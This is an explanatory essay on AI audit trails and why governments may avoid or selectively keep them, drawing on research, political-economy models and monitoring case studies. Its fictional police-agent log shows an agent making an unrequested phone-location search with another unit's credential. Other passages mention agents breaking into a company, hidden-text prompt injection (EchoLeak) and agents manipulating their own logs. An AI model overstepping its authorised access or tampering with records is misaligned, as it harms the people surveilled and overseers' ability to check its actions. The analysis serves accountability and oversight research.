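# Why governments may avoid audit trails on their AI systems, and what that does to AI safety

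## What an AI audit trail records and who reads it

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who used a system, what they asked it to do and what it did. An organisation keeps one so that someone else can check it later. The trail is built from logs, which are entries that a computer system writes automatically. Banks, hospitals and police forces have long kept audit trails for their databases. Ministries, police and armies are now adopting artificial intelligence, and an audit trail is often the only way to find out afterwards what an AI system did and on whose orders.

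An official can misuse a government AI system, for example by having it follow a journalist. The model can also misbehave, meaning that it acts against its instructions or beyond its authorised limits, whatever the official wanted. A good audit trail shows both. A government that uses AI for surveillance, repression or corruption has an obvious reason not to keep one, but without one it also loses the evidence that a model misbehaved. AI safety researchers worry about losing that evidence mainly because of the risk of loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, counts behaviour in current models that undermines control as an early warning of such a situation.

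### One log entry, field by field

The entry below is fictional and concerns a police AI agent, a language model that can call other software and work through a task over many steps. Here, it searches databases and drafts a report. Real police forces increasingly use AI to sort, search and analyse evidence, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. The maker of one such tool, Longeye, claims in The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* (2026) to have processed 25 million files for 35 agencies so far this year.

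| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Detective 4471, station terminal |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 02:14:07 to 02:18:52 |
| Stated purpose | "Investigation" |
| Prompt | "List every sighting of plate KLM 482 since 1 January and draft a two-page report on the driver's movements. Use the plate readers, the vehicle register and our case notes, nothing else." |
| Model version | Requested: casework-agent. Reported by the provider: casework-agent, build of 9 March |
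| Tools called | (1) plate-reader search; (2) vehicle register; (3) case-note search; (4) phone-location portal, under the organised-crime unit's credential; (5) report writer |
| Data touched | 143 plate sightings; one registration record; two case notes; 60 days of phone locations |
| Output | Two-page draft with home address, workplace and usual Thursday route |
| Human approval | Detective 4471, 02:19:30 |

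The user and time fields link the work to a person and a time. This is harder with an agent, because the software may act under the detective's own permissions or under a separate account. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain, including the identity behind each tool call. That identity matters here because the fourth call used another unit's credential.

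The stated purpose is the least reliable field, because the user types it in. Milwaukee prosecutors allege that a police officer searched Flock, a network of cameras that read number plates, 179 times to track a woman he was dating and her former partner. He gave "investigation" as the reason every time, according to the charging documents cited in International Business Times UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. Straight Arrow News' *Police officer's arrest highlights private surveillance concerns over Flock cameras* describes a document, obtained by the news site 404 Media, in which a police intelligence centre near Houston reportedly told officers to be "as vague as permissible" in their Flock searches. These cases, like the other plate-reader cases below, come from the United States and involve no AI agent, but an agent's log would have the same weakness.

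The prompt is the order in the detective's own words, and it sets the limits of what the agent may do. The model version identifies the software that received the order. The supplier, the company that makes or hosts the model, may change the model while a police force keeps requesting it under the same name. For that reason, the test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model the researcher requested and the one the supplier reports. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an imagined bank whose chatbot gives a customer unsuitable advice. With a trail, the bank does not have to reconstruct versions, settings and approvals from memory, but it must still study the logs and interview staff to learn why the advice was bad.

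The tools and data fields record what the agent did, as opposed to what it wrote. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that links a single tool call to the session, the agent's plan at that moment and the permission it used. With such entries, an investigator could find which calls used a certain permission after the plan had changed. The output and approval fields come last. The approval field shows that a human took 38 seconds to sign off on two pages, and that the same person had given the original order.

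### Misuse and misbehaviour in the same lines

Suppose the plate belongs to the detective's former partner and no case file mentions her. The user, time, prompt and data fields are then evidence of an unlawful search, and a prosecutor could build a case on them. In its first three calls, the agent did exactly what the detective told it to. The detective was at fault, so fixing the model would not have prevented the search.

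Suppose instead that the plate belongs to a real suspect and the detective has every right to search for it. The fourth call is still wrong. The prompt limited the agent to three named sources, but it also searched the phone-location portal, using a credential that nobody had given it for the job. That would be model misbehaviour even in a scrupulous police force. Milder cases have occurred on private machines. One user gave an agent remote access to his computer, and it made changes he had not intended that left the computer unusable. More serious cases have also occurred, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

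The prompt lets an outsider tell whether the detective asked for the phone records or the agent retrieved them on its own. Without it, the detective can blame the agent, the supplier can blame the detective, and nobody can check either claim. An official who deletes the entry to hide an unlawful search therefore also deletes the evidence of any tool call that nobody asked for, probably without thinking about the model.

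Responsibility is not always so easy to assign. If the detective had typed "find whatever you can on this driver", the phone-location search might count as a broad interpretation of a vague order, and the detective would share the blame.

### Four readers

A superior reads the trail to check on subordinates. In Orange City, Florida, the police department audited an officer's plate-reader searches after his former girlfriend reported him. The audit found 69 searches of her plate in seven months, 24 of her mother's and 15 of her brother's, according to an affidavit reported by the Miami Herald. The officer had told a detective that he ran her plate ten times. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Police officer arrested after using Flock cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026) reports that an internal audit in Mooresville, North Carolina, found that an officer had used the Flock camera system 31 times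 for personal purposes, which investigators allege she denied. For this, a superior needs a record of the user, the time, the target and the stated purpose, and can do without most of the model's intermediate reasoning.

A domestic overseer, such as a court, parliament, auditor or inspector, needs those same fields plus the legal basis for the search. The overseer also needs to know that the entry is complete and unaltered, because the superior may be part of the wrongdoing. A bill published by the New York State Senate, which is not law, would require AI software used for police reports to record who used AI on a report, what changed after the first draft and which materials went into it. This record could be very useful to a defence lawyer. But the bill doesn't require the model version or the tool calls, so a trail could comply and still omit the fourth call in the example.

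Outside parties are the supplier, a court in another country, or a foreign state. None of them can give orders to the operator, which is the ministry, agency, police force or army that runs the system. They need enough detail to connect an entry with a particular customer and with a breach of contract or law, in a form that does not depend on the operator's word. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, relies on such records when he says of police users that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A case in Shively, Kentucky, gives his claim some support. Flock's new AI auditing tool flagged an officer there who, authorities allege, had tracked his former girlfriend more than 2,000 times, CNN's Mark Morales reported.

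The person investigating a model's misbehaviour may be an engineer at the supplier, a member of a government safety institute or an independent researcher. They need the prompt, the text the model read, its reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the exact version of the software. They have little need to know who the detective is, so in principle the user's name could be removed. But they cannot do without the prompt, which contains the plate number and what the detective wanted to know about the driver.

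### Why an agent needs a fuller record

For a face-matching tool or a chatbot, a record of the input and output may be enough to establish what happened. But an agent's failure unfolds over a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, and the error may lie in any of them. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for trails that can reconstruct "an extended decision and action chain". For an agent, the nine fields above are a summary, and the trail should also include a record of every step.

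Which records, exactly? The fullest published answer is that of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, who borrowed from the way aviation investigates accidents. They sort the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and methods, its standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information in the particular case. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the label carries no claim that the agent has a mind like a person's. Each kind of cause is a hypothesis, and each hypothesis needs its own evidence. Applied to the unrequested phone-location search, the scheme looks like this:

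| Possible cause of the fourth call | Kind | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The build of 9 March changed how the agent selects tools | System | Exact version and change log |
| The system prompt tells the agent to use every available source | System | System prompt |
| A case note contained hidden text that told the agent to fetch phone records | Contextual | Full text of the notes the agent read |
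| The agent had access to a credential it did not need | Contextual | List of tools and access rights |
| The agent overlooked the words "nothing else" | Cognitive | Reasoning trace, read against the prompt and the actions |

The reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. The trace, the model's actions, and metadata such as timestamps are among the few records relevant to all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so an investigator has to compare the trace with the tool calls.

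EchoLeak is a real example of the hidden-text row. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with concealed instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices left out the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the details of the fix. From outside, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway, and the two faults need different repairs.

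Ezell and colleagues propose publishing only part of this. An incident report would by default include the exact version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, with anonymised user identifiers, and provide them to investigators on request. The proposal also includes a standard minimum retention period, with longer periods for riskier uses. At the time, Anthropic kept records for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Where no regulation requires cooperation, the scheme depends on voluntary cooperation, which is a lot to assume of a security service.

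For cases where someone has tampered with an agent, Pustozerova and colleagues would also record what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it could have used and which it did use, and how much freedom it was designed to have and how much it exercised. Delegation needs a record too, because responsibility can become unclear as agents hand work to one another. For each hand-over, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. If the police agent had passed its phone-location request to a second agent in the organised-crime unit, a log without those fields would show an ordinary search by that unit.

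### A log that exists, a log that is protected, a log that somebody reads

These fields are useful only if the system records them, and the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* mentions that some AI products let users turn the audit trail off. Even a complete log is weak evidence if the people whose misconduct it records can edit it.

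The usual protection against tampering is a chain of fingerprints. A mathematical function H turns any text into a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. The fingerprint of entry number n covers both the entry eₙ and the previous fingerprint: hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁). If the detective later deletes the phone-location line, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one no longer match. An operator who controls the whole log can still hide the change by recomputing the chain from the altered entry onwards, unless someone outside already holds a copy of a later fingerprint. The chain does not detect a false purpose or an entry that the system failed to write.

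The agent itself might tamper with the audit trail, as the operator might. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent may manipulate logs if someone has programmed or compromised it to do so. The test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* hides its logging software from the agent, which is a sensible precaution whenever an agent can access the machine that stores its records.

Reading the logs is a separate job. The Singapore companion report leaves it to deployers to protect logs and set up monitoring and alerts on them. In a police force, the deployer is the operator. Milwaukee's log contained all 179 of an officer's alleged searches, but they came to light only because one of the people he had allegedly tracked looked up a plate number on HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that collects Flock audit data released by local governments. The department then revoked most officers' access to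 the database, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

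## When a ruler gains from keeping records and when from having none

An audit trail can help the person at the top of a government as well as threaten him. It tells a minister what his officers do with an AI system, and it may one day tell a court what he ordered them to do. A decision-maker who thinks only of his own interests will keep a trail if

B + q·d·h > C + p·L

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values in the table are made up, in arbitrary units.

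| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yearly value of the trail for controlling subordinates | 3 |
| q | Yearly chance of serious model misbehaviour | 0.05 |
| d | Added chance of catching the misbehaviour in time | 0.6 |
| h | Harm that the decision-maker himself would bear | 20 |
| C | Yearly cost of the trail | 1 |
| p | Yearly chance that the record reaches someone able to punish him | 0.1 |
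| L | What he would then lose | 50 |

The left side is 3 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.6 and the right side is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6, so the ruler keeps no audit trail.

Suppose the misbehaviour would do 400 units of harm to everyone together. Replacing 20 with 400 makes the left side 3 + 12 = 15, so society would want the trail that the ruler rejects. It would want the trail even without B, since the left side would still be 12, twice the right. One could argue for leaving B out in a repressive state, where better control of the secret police may only mean more efficient repression. The right side also counts the ruler's punishment as a loss, and the people he has wronged would probably not see it as one.

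It takes a lot to change the ruler's mind through the safety term. If misbehaviour were twice as likely and the trail certain to catch it, the left side would rise only to 5. He would have to bear more than 100 of the 400 units himself before the trail paid off. That is conceivable for loss of control, since an AI system that nobody can stop might remove the ruler along with everyone else, but he would have to believe in the danger first. The terms B and p matter more in this example. The ruler would keep the trail if he put the yearly chance of exposure below about 5%, or if controlling his subordinates were worth more than 5.4 to him. (A record confined to the model's behaviour would also carry a smaller L.)

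### Why autocrats want information about their own officials

Political economists have good reasons to doubt that autocrats simply dislike records, which would put B near zero. A ruler depends on thousands of officials whom he cannot watch, and those who steal or do their jobs badly cost him revenue and make people angry at the regime. Most of the formal work on this problem concerns newspapers and published statistics, and none of the studies below examines AI logs.

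Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, consider a dictator who needs competent bureaucrats but cannot tell who is competent. A free press helps him find out, so he can reward and punish the right people. But it also shows citizens how badly he governs, which helps them organise against him. A dictator with oil has less reason to allow a free press, because he can live off the oil even if his bureaucracy is poor, and he has more to lose in a revolt. They tested this with data on many countries over time and found less media freedom in oil-rich countries, especially under non-democratic governments. This fits the theory, although oil may also restrict the press in other ways.

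Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, adds that a regime can allow a partly free press. In his model, the regime lets reporters expose lower-level officials because this deters some corruption. But many such stories at once would show discontented people how numerous they are, so the regime adjusts how much reporting it permits to the level of social tension.

Studies of Chinese censorship find this kind of selectivity. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove any. They found that the censors tolerated criticism of the government and targeted collective expression. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. The results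 indicated that censors tend to tolerate complaints about the government's performance and block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role, and that they are far more likely to censor criticism that combines the two.

But neither study establishes that leaders use the surviving criticism to discipline officials, the part of Lorentzen's argument that matters most here. The room for criticism has also shrunk on economic issues. According to *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020), reporters once had leeway on these issues, but the state has since restricted economic journalism and even arrested people for reporting bad economic news. This could fit Lorentzen's model as a response to rising tension. The article also describes another cause, in which companies press the state to censor bad news about them or pay media firms to drop it.

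A ruler who tolerates newspapers to learn about his officials should find an internal audit trail even more attractive, because he can use it to find out which police officer sold phone records without the public learning anything. This is an inference from the models, and it holds only while the trail stays internal.

### Rivals near the top

Autocrats may also publish records to protect themselves from the people around them. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018), in *Why do Autocrats Disclose?*, argue that some publish economic data to frighten their rivals. When bad figures are public, each citizen knows that others have seen them too, which makes mass protest more likely. Protest is even more likely after a coup, when the regime looks weak, so rivals who could lose everything in an uprising have a reason not to oust the leader.

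In the model, the leader takes a share λ of the regime's income, which is more than half. The rest of the elite gets 1 − λ, multiplied by a bonus r if the regime stays united. An uprising succeeds with probability u, which rises with disclosure. If the elite has removed the leader, the probability is ωu, where ω is greater than 1. The elite leaves him in office when

(1 − u)(1 − λ)r ≥ (1 − ωu)λ

Suppose λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and ω is 2. The leader then has to disclose enough to raise the chance of an uprising to about 17%, at which point a coup no longer pays. If he is so entrenched that removing him would shake the regime twice as hard (ω = 4), about 6% is enough. Secure rulers therefore disclose less. (The numbers are again made up; Hollyer and colleagues give the general result.)

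Hollyer and colleagues used an index of how much economic data governments reported to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with a 35 to 40% lower risk of a coup. The estimate is imprecise. With one way of classifying regimes, the 95% interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 58% reduction, and with another it starts at about zero. New leaders disclosed slightly more than established ones, and personalist regimes, in which power rests on one person, disclosed less. Hollyer and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their earlier work also points to a drawback of disclosure for autocrats, since the same increase in the index went with a 38 to 61% higher risk that the autocracy would give way to democracy.

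*Intra-elite Conflict and Information Disclosure* reaches a partly similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, an autocrat is more likely to choose a transparent system when she faces intense competition from an opposing faction, but less likely when her faction's hold on power depends on her own survival.

None of this applies directly to a secret log, which cannot set off mass protests. A model by Boix and Svolik, which Hollyer and colleagues also discuss, is a closer parallel. In it, only the elite has the information, which concerns the leader's attempts to gain more power. Coups become less likely when his allies can see what he is doing, presumably because they don't have to act on suspicion alone. A leader who shares power may therefore have to accept some record of his decisions, including what he asks of an AI system, to keep his allies' trust.

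### Archives that outlived the regimes that made them

Repressive states have kept enormous records. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left behind more than 100 kilometres of files. It used them to watch and control the population and to manage its informers. Handlers wrote reports on their meetings with informers, which superiors could use to check on both. Citizens occupied the Stasi's offices in the winter of 1989–90, and from 1992 people could read their own files. Many learned which friends and colleagues had informed on them.

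Guatemala's National Police kept identity cards, arrest records, surveillance reports and much routine paperwork through the country's civil war, which ended in 1996. In 2005 staff of the human rights ombudsman came across about 80 million pages of these records in a police compound in Guatemala City. In 2010 prosecutors used documents from the archive to convict two former policemen for the 1984 disappearance of Edgar Fernando García, a student and union activist. Three years later a court convicted a former national police chief in the same case.

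Neither archive involved AI, and surviving archives are a biased sample because nobody can count the ones that regimes destroyed or never created. But they do show that repressive regimes can keep records. They also suggest that rulers misjudge p, the chance of exposure. If p in the first example is 1% instead of 10%, the right side falls to 1.5 and keeping the trail makes sense. A regime that expects to last for decades may well assume a chance that low. When the East German state began to collapse, p rose within weeks, and Stasi officers started shredding files and tearing them up by hand.

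### The prediction of selective logging

A ruler can choose which fields to record and for which users, but the inequality assumes that he keeps the whole trail or none of it. The next table splits the totals from the first example between records of officers' searches and records of the ruler's own orders. The split is as arbitrary as the totals, except that it assumes a ruler learns a lot from records of his officers' searches and nothing from records of his own orders.

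| | Officers' searches | Ruler's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value for control (B) | 3 | 0 |
| Value for safety (q·d·h) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost (C) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected punishment (p·L) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Net gain to the ruler | +2.3 | −4.7 |

Compared with having no trail, a complete trail leaves the ruler 2.4 worse off, but half a trail leaves him 2.3 better off. The prediction is therefore that he will log selectively, recording some users, uses or fields and leaving out others. In a police force with an AI agent, for example, the log would show every plate number a detective looked up, but not the interior minister's instruction to add 40 journalists to the watch list, because that came by telephone or through an account the log does not cover.

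The table's safety value for a partial audit trail is probably too high, because investigators who cannot see the minister's order cannot tell whether the agent exceeded it.

History supports the prediction only in part. The East German leadership kept minutes of its National Defence Council, and German courts later used them against council members over the killings at the border. Boix and Svolik's model offers one possible explanation, since members of a collective leadership want to know what the others have agreed to. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos filmed himself paying bribes, apparently to keep power over the people he paid. These records of his own crimes were useful to him, so their B was far from zero. In 2000 a television channel broadcast one of the tapes, and the government fell within weeks.

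Records of subordinates can also implicate their superiors. The Guatemalan police documents showed who reported to whom, which helped prosecutors move from the two policemen to their chief. A careful ruler would want to keep those links out of the records too, and officials below him have their own reasons to resist logging of their actions. Selective logging seems most likely under a personalist ruler who shares power with nobody and has some fear of a future trial. No one appears to have tested this on the logs of government AI systems.

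### Peterson's model: records as a map for a successor

A record endangers a ruler if it shows that he broke the rules, but protects him if it shows that every step passed review. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, builds a formal model around the second possibility. The model uses no data from any country and concerns democracies that later come under an autocratic government.

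Peterson's example is a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against his opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional bureaucracy, he would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and some might refuse or leak. If the agency checks its decisions with a language model, his staff can revise a submission until it passes, then reuse the wording that worked.

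The model has three stages. Safeguards come first, because laws and institutions change slowly. Under pressure to save money and time, the government then chooses how much of its work to route through AI-assisted review (the scale, x) and how far to standardise that review (the codification, s, from 0 to 1). Finally, a successor, who with some probability is an autocrat, inherits the system. Human reviewers can handle only so many borderline cases, so a government that expands the system has to standardise more of its decisions.

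The autocrat can break the rules openly, which succeeds with probability F₀. He can also search for harmful actions that pass review, which is possible because no law settles every case in advance. Peterson calls the line between what passes and what draws a flag the "alignment surface", a term that has nothing to do with alignment in the AI safety sense. The probability that this search succeeds is

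W = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η·x·s))

Here μ₀ is the weakness that exists without any standardised system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit such a system. Better safeguards lower both. Scale gives the autocrat more places to try, and codification lets him use what he learns in one place elsewhere.

The threshold follows from the formula. Suppose that a 50% chance of success is the most a country will tolerate, and that μ₀ is 0.1, η is 1 and s is 0.8. W then passes 50% when x reaches (0.693 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.74, so the system becomes dangerous once it covers about three quarters of official decisions. If safeguards halve η, the critical value rises to about 1.48. That is more than all decisions, so the country never reaches the threshold. (These values are illustrative and do not come from Peterson.)

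Codification also makes open abuse easier to detect, so its overall effect can go either way. If F₀′ is the change in F₀ for a small increase in codification, which is normally negative, more codification raises the total risk when

(1 − F₀)·η·x > −F₀′

If F₀ is 0.2, η is 1 and x is 0.5, the left side is 0.4. Early on, rules and records might reduce open abuse at a rate of 0.6, which is above 0.4, so adding more would make the country safer. Once they have deterred blatant violations, the rate might fall to 0.3, and further codification would then help the autocrat get through the review more than it would stop him from breaking the rules. Peterson expects this reversal mainly where governments already use AI review on a large scale. It may never happen if codification shrinks the legal grey area fast enough.

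Peterson separates two things that his basic model combines. Auditability, the ability of overseers to see and challenge what happened, only ever lowers the risk. The danger comes from standardised approval criteria that insiders can learn and reuse. Reforms often introduce the two together, so more auditability can appear to raise the risk. Peterson therefore rejects reading the model as an argument for keeping fewer records. Dropping the logs would be a mistake, because the successor would still have the criteria and the overseers would have lost their evidence.

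As remedies, a government can limit how many versions of a proposal one office may submit, separate the people who test proposals from those who carry them out, and give courts the means to reverse a harmful decision quickly. Peterson warns that AI use may grow faster than governments can build these protections. He also shows that a later democratic government may undo only part of an inherited system because rebuilding it costs too much.

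Logs could help here too, if they cover failed attempts. Peterson expects internal records to contain traces of this kind of search, such as repeated rewording around the approval criteria. A log of all 30 drafts would expose the search, provided someone outside the successor's control could read it, whereas the approved 30th draft alone would look like an ordinary lawful decision.

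## Why officials below the ruler resist being recorded

A ruler who wants an audit trail still needs other people to build it. An interior minister can order the police to log every search by an AI agent, but an IT manager chooses which events the software records, a database administrator controls who can edit the records, and a station commander decides what to do about the results. Like the ruler, each of them weighs what he would gain from the records against what he would risk. A commander who takes a share of his officers' bribes gains little from better control over them, and he would be the one to go to prison if the records exposed the bribes.

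If that commander also chooses the log's settings, he can leave out a field or exempt an account that would expose him, and the trail will still look complete to the minister. The best evidence for this problem involves older technology in two democracies, a payment system in Malawi and attendance machines in India. The one case that involves AI, from China, rests mostly on press reports.

### Malawi's deleted payments

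In 2005 Malawi's government introduced IFMIS, a computer system for its budgets, accounts and payments to suppliers. Once a payment passed the required checks, the Accountant General's Department printed a cheque drawn on the central bank, according to the Basel Institute on Governance, an anti-corruption organisation. The department's own IT staff also controlled access to the system.

In 2013 a huge fraud came to light, which Malawians call Cashgate. The main investigation is Baker Tilly's *Forensic Audit Report on Fraud and Mismanagement of Malawi Government Finances* (2014), which the British firm prepared for Malawi's National Audit Office. It found that thieves had taken more than K13 billion (about $32.5 million) between April and September 2013, as reported in The Nation's *PAC rejects audit report*. (A later article in the same newspaper gives K24 billion for the same months.)

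Officials signed cheques to businesses, and someone deleted the matching transactions from IFMIS. The Accountant General at the time, who held the post for only six months, signed 32 cheques between June and September. The auditors linked 14 cheques, worth K424 million, to deleted transactions, and his department's IT staff delayed giving them the read-only access to IFMIS they had requested, The Nation reported. The auditors concluded that he and his assistant could be considered to have failed in their duty to check payments. That conclusion does not mean that either of them stole money or deleted anything.

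Deleting the entries still left traces, because the cheques had passed through banks. A later analysis compared bank payments with the cashbook in IFMIS and found significant discrepancies, according to The Nation's *Inside forensic analysis report*. But a second copy of the records helps only if whoever holds it cooperates. The central bank gave Baker Tilly access to 11 of the government's 554 accounts, according to The Nation's *Audit faults RBM, banks*. The audit office also complained that commercial banks had withheld information and sometimes chased local auditors away, amaBhungane's *Malawi’s commercial banks’ role in Cashgate must be investigated* reported.

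Not everyone in the Accountant General's Department wanted the records gone. The British government's page *Audit report on fraud and mismanagement in Malawi* (2014) says the department's own staff spotted the first irregularities in a routine budget check, but the Basel Institute on Governance says a violent incident led to the fraud's exposure.

### Nurses with exempt days

Officials can defeat a record without stealing anything or deleting entries. From early 2006, the charity Seva Mandir recorded whether government nurses in Udaipur district, Rajasthan, India, came to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated the scheme as a randomised experiment. Each monitored nurse had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day with a machine that printed the date and time. If she missed more than half of her monitored days in a month, she would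 lose pay for each absence, and if she did so for a second month, the government would suspend her.

The experiment covered 72 health posts with one nurse and 28 with two. Of the one-nurse posts, 33 were monitored on Mondays. At 16 of the two-nurse posts, Seva Mandir monitored, three days a week, the nurse who was on a temporary contract. Field staff measured actual attendance separately, through unannounced visits.

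At first the scheme worked well. Between May and October 2006, the visitors found the nurse present on 59% of monitored days at the one-nurse posts with a machine, compared with 30% at those without. Between November and the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July the monitored nurses came in less often than the unmonitored ones. At the two-nurse posts the effect lasted longer, but it had also disappeared by the end.

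Yet the official records did not show a rise in absence. As attendance fell, they instead showed more "exempt days", when a nurse had permission to work elsewhere, and more days when her machine did not work. Nurses had told Seva Mandir they would throw the machines at a wall, and some machines looked as if somebody had. A nurse with a broken machine went unmonitored until she met the charity's staff to replace it, so she had a reason to avoid meeting them.

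A nurse could break a machine on her own, but she needed her superiors to approve exempt days. Officials at the local health centre had to accept her excuses, and the district's chief medical officer received graphs showing the growth in exemptions. The health centres refused to give the researchers their own lists. The increase in exemptions came from surveys and vaccination work in the villages, where nobody could check whether the nurse had turned up. Official meetings, which the researchers could verify, had not become more frequent.

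The health administration sabotaged its own scheme by granting exemptions that satisfied both the district head and the nurses. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the idea came from the district head, so health officials could hardly refuse it, but they also had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Everyone had followed the rules on paper, so the district head had no grounds to discipline anybody. An AI log could fail in the same way if officials labelled each gap as a test, a system fault or an urgent operation, and no supervisor was willing to question the label.

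### Doctors whom the state was afraid to lose

A charity had brought the idea to Udaipur, and the government there may never have really wanted it. In Karnataka, in southern India, the state health department designed the monitoring itself and raised the money. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017), in *The devil is in the details*, studied the pilot, which put fingerprint readers in 140 of 322 health centres, chosen at random. Staff scanned a thumb on arrival and departure, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital. The researchers made seven rounds of surprise visits between August 2011 and November 2012.

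Attendance among nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists rose by about 7 percentage points, from a base of 40%. Attendance among doctors, who were present in only 31% of the checks at centres without the readers, showed no detectable change. The overall effect lasted about ten months and then seemed to shrink as the pilot wound down.

The state had planned to deduct absences from employees' leave but never did. Doctors could excuse themselves for up to five days a month, which the department had raised from three, and nurses for up to two. Any further absence needed approval from a sub-district health officer. These officers were under orders to give approval rarely, but they almost always gave it, and they told the researchers that they expected a doctor to turn up about 16 days a month. The programme's director scolded the officers in three video conferences. They apologised and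 promised to do better, but attendance did not rise in the days that followed.

The reluctance extended to senior officials, who eventually closed the pilot because they were unable and unwilling to enforce the penalties. To deduct earned leave, an officer had to send written notices, wait for replies and then get the agreement of a director outside the programme, who passed the case to another department. State officials also feared that doctors would leave for private practice. Dhaliwal and Hanna take this fear seriously. Doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied with several aspects of their jobs, and fewer new nurses, technicians and pharmacists joined those centres.

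Nurses still came in earlier, perhaps because they disliked looking delinquent, and the share of low-birth-weight babies fell by 4.6 percentage points, although that estimate is imprecise. But there were signs that graft shifted to where the machine could not record it. Women near the monitored centres paid more for deliveries and knew less about the state benefits they were entitled to, which is consistent with staff making up for their lost freedom at patients' expense.

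The data were also flawed. In 43% of the checks that found an employee at work, the employee had left no fingerprint that day. A superior who punished someone on this evidence would have faced a fair number of justified appeals.

### The teachers whose monitoring lasted

Seva Mandir had already tried a similar scheme on the teachers in its village schools, about 40% of whom were absent at any time. It monitored them strictly and tied their pay to attendance. Absence halved and pupils' test scores rose by 0.2 of a standard deviation. Banerjee and colleagues describe these results as much more sustained than those for the nurses.

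The same charity, Seva Mandir, monitored both the teachers and the nurses, and neither group had an obvious reason to like it. The big difference was who acted on the record. Seva Mandir employed the teachers, so it could tie their pay to attendance in their terms of employment and enforce this without asking anyone. For the nurses, it could only send reports to officials who had their own reasons to ignore them. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network behind these studies, concludes that supervisors with any discretion over the incentives will quickly undermine them.

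The size of the organization also matters. Dhaliwal and Hanna note that the teacher scheme covered only about 60 one-teacher schools, with few people between the top and the classroom, whereas a state has rigid employment rules and many layers of managers. A small unit that reports directly to a ruler might therefore get reliable logs where a national police force would not. But if consequences follow automatically from a log, errors in the log will affect them too, and an AI system's log could be as patchy as Karnataka's fingerprint records.

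### Zero Trust

Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in 2019 (*Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*) that Chinese officials were resisting an AI system built to catch corrupt colleagues. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed it with the Communist Party's internal control bodies, and it could compare more than 150 protected databases, according to a summary of the article on Dailymotion. It looked for suspicious property transfers, building projects, land purchases and house demolitions, and for sudden growth in officials' bank savings. Zero Trust used AI to examine records of what officials had done, which is different from keeping an audit trail of an AI system.

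Chen reported that the system had helped to catch 8,721 officials in a trial limited to 30 counties and cities. Another retelling, by Fanatical Futurist (2019), adds that some went to prison but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. A researcher on the project said the trial had begun in poor, remote areas to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful. Even there, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, were reportedly switching the system off.

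The account of the shutdown comes from a researcher on the project, and it is an inference that the local governments wanted to hide corruption. A more innocent explanation is also possible. A researcher quoted in Futurism's *Did it work too well?* conceded that the system was usually right but bad at explaining its conclusions. An honest county government might not want to investigate its staff based on conclusions that were poorly explained.

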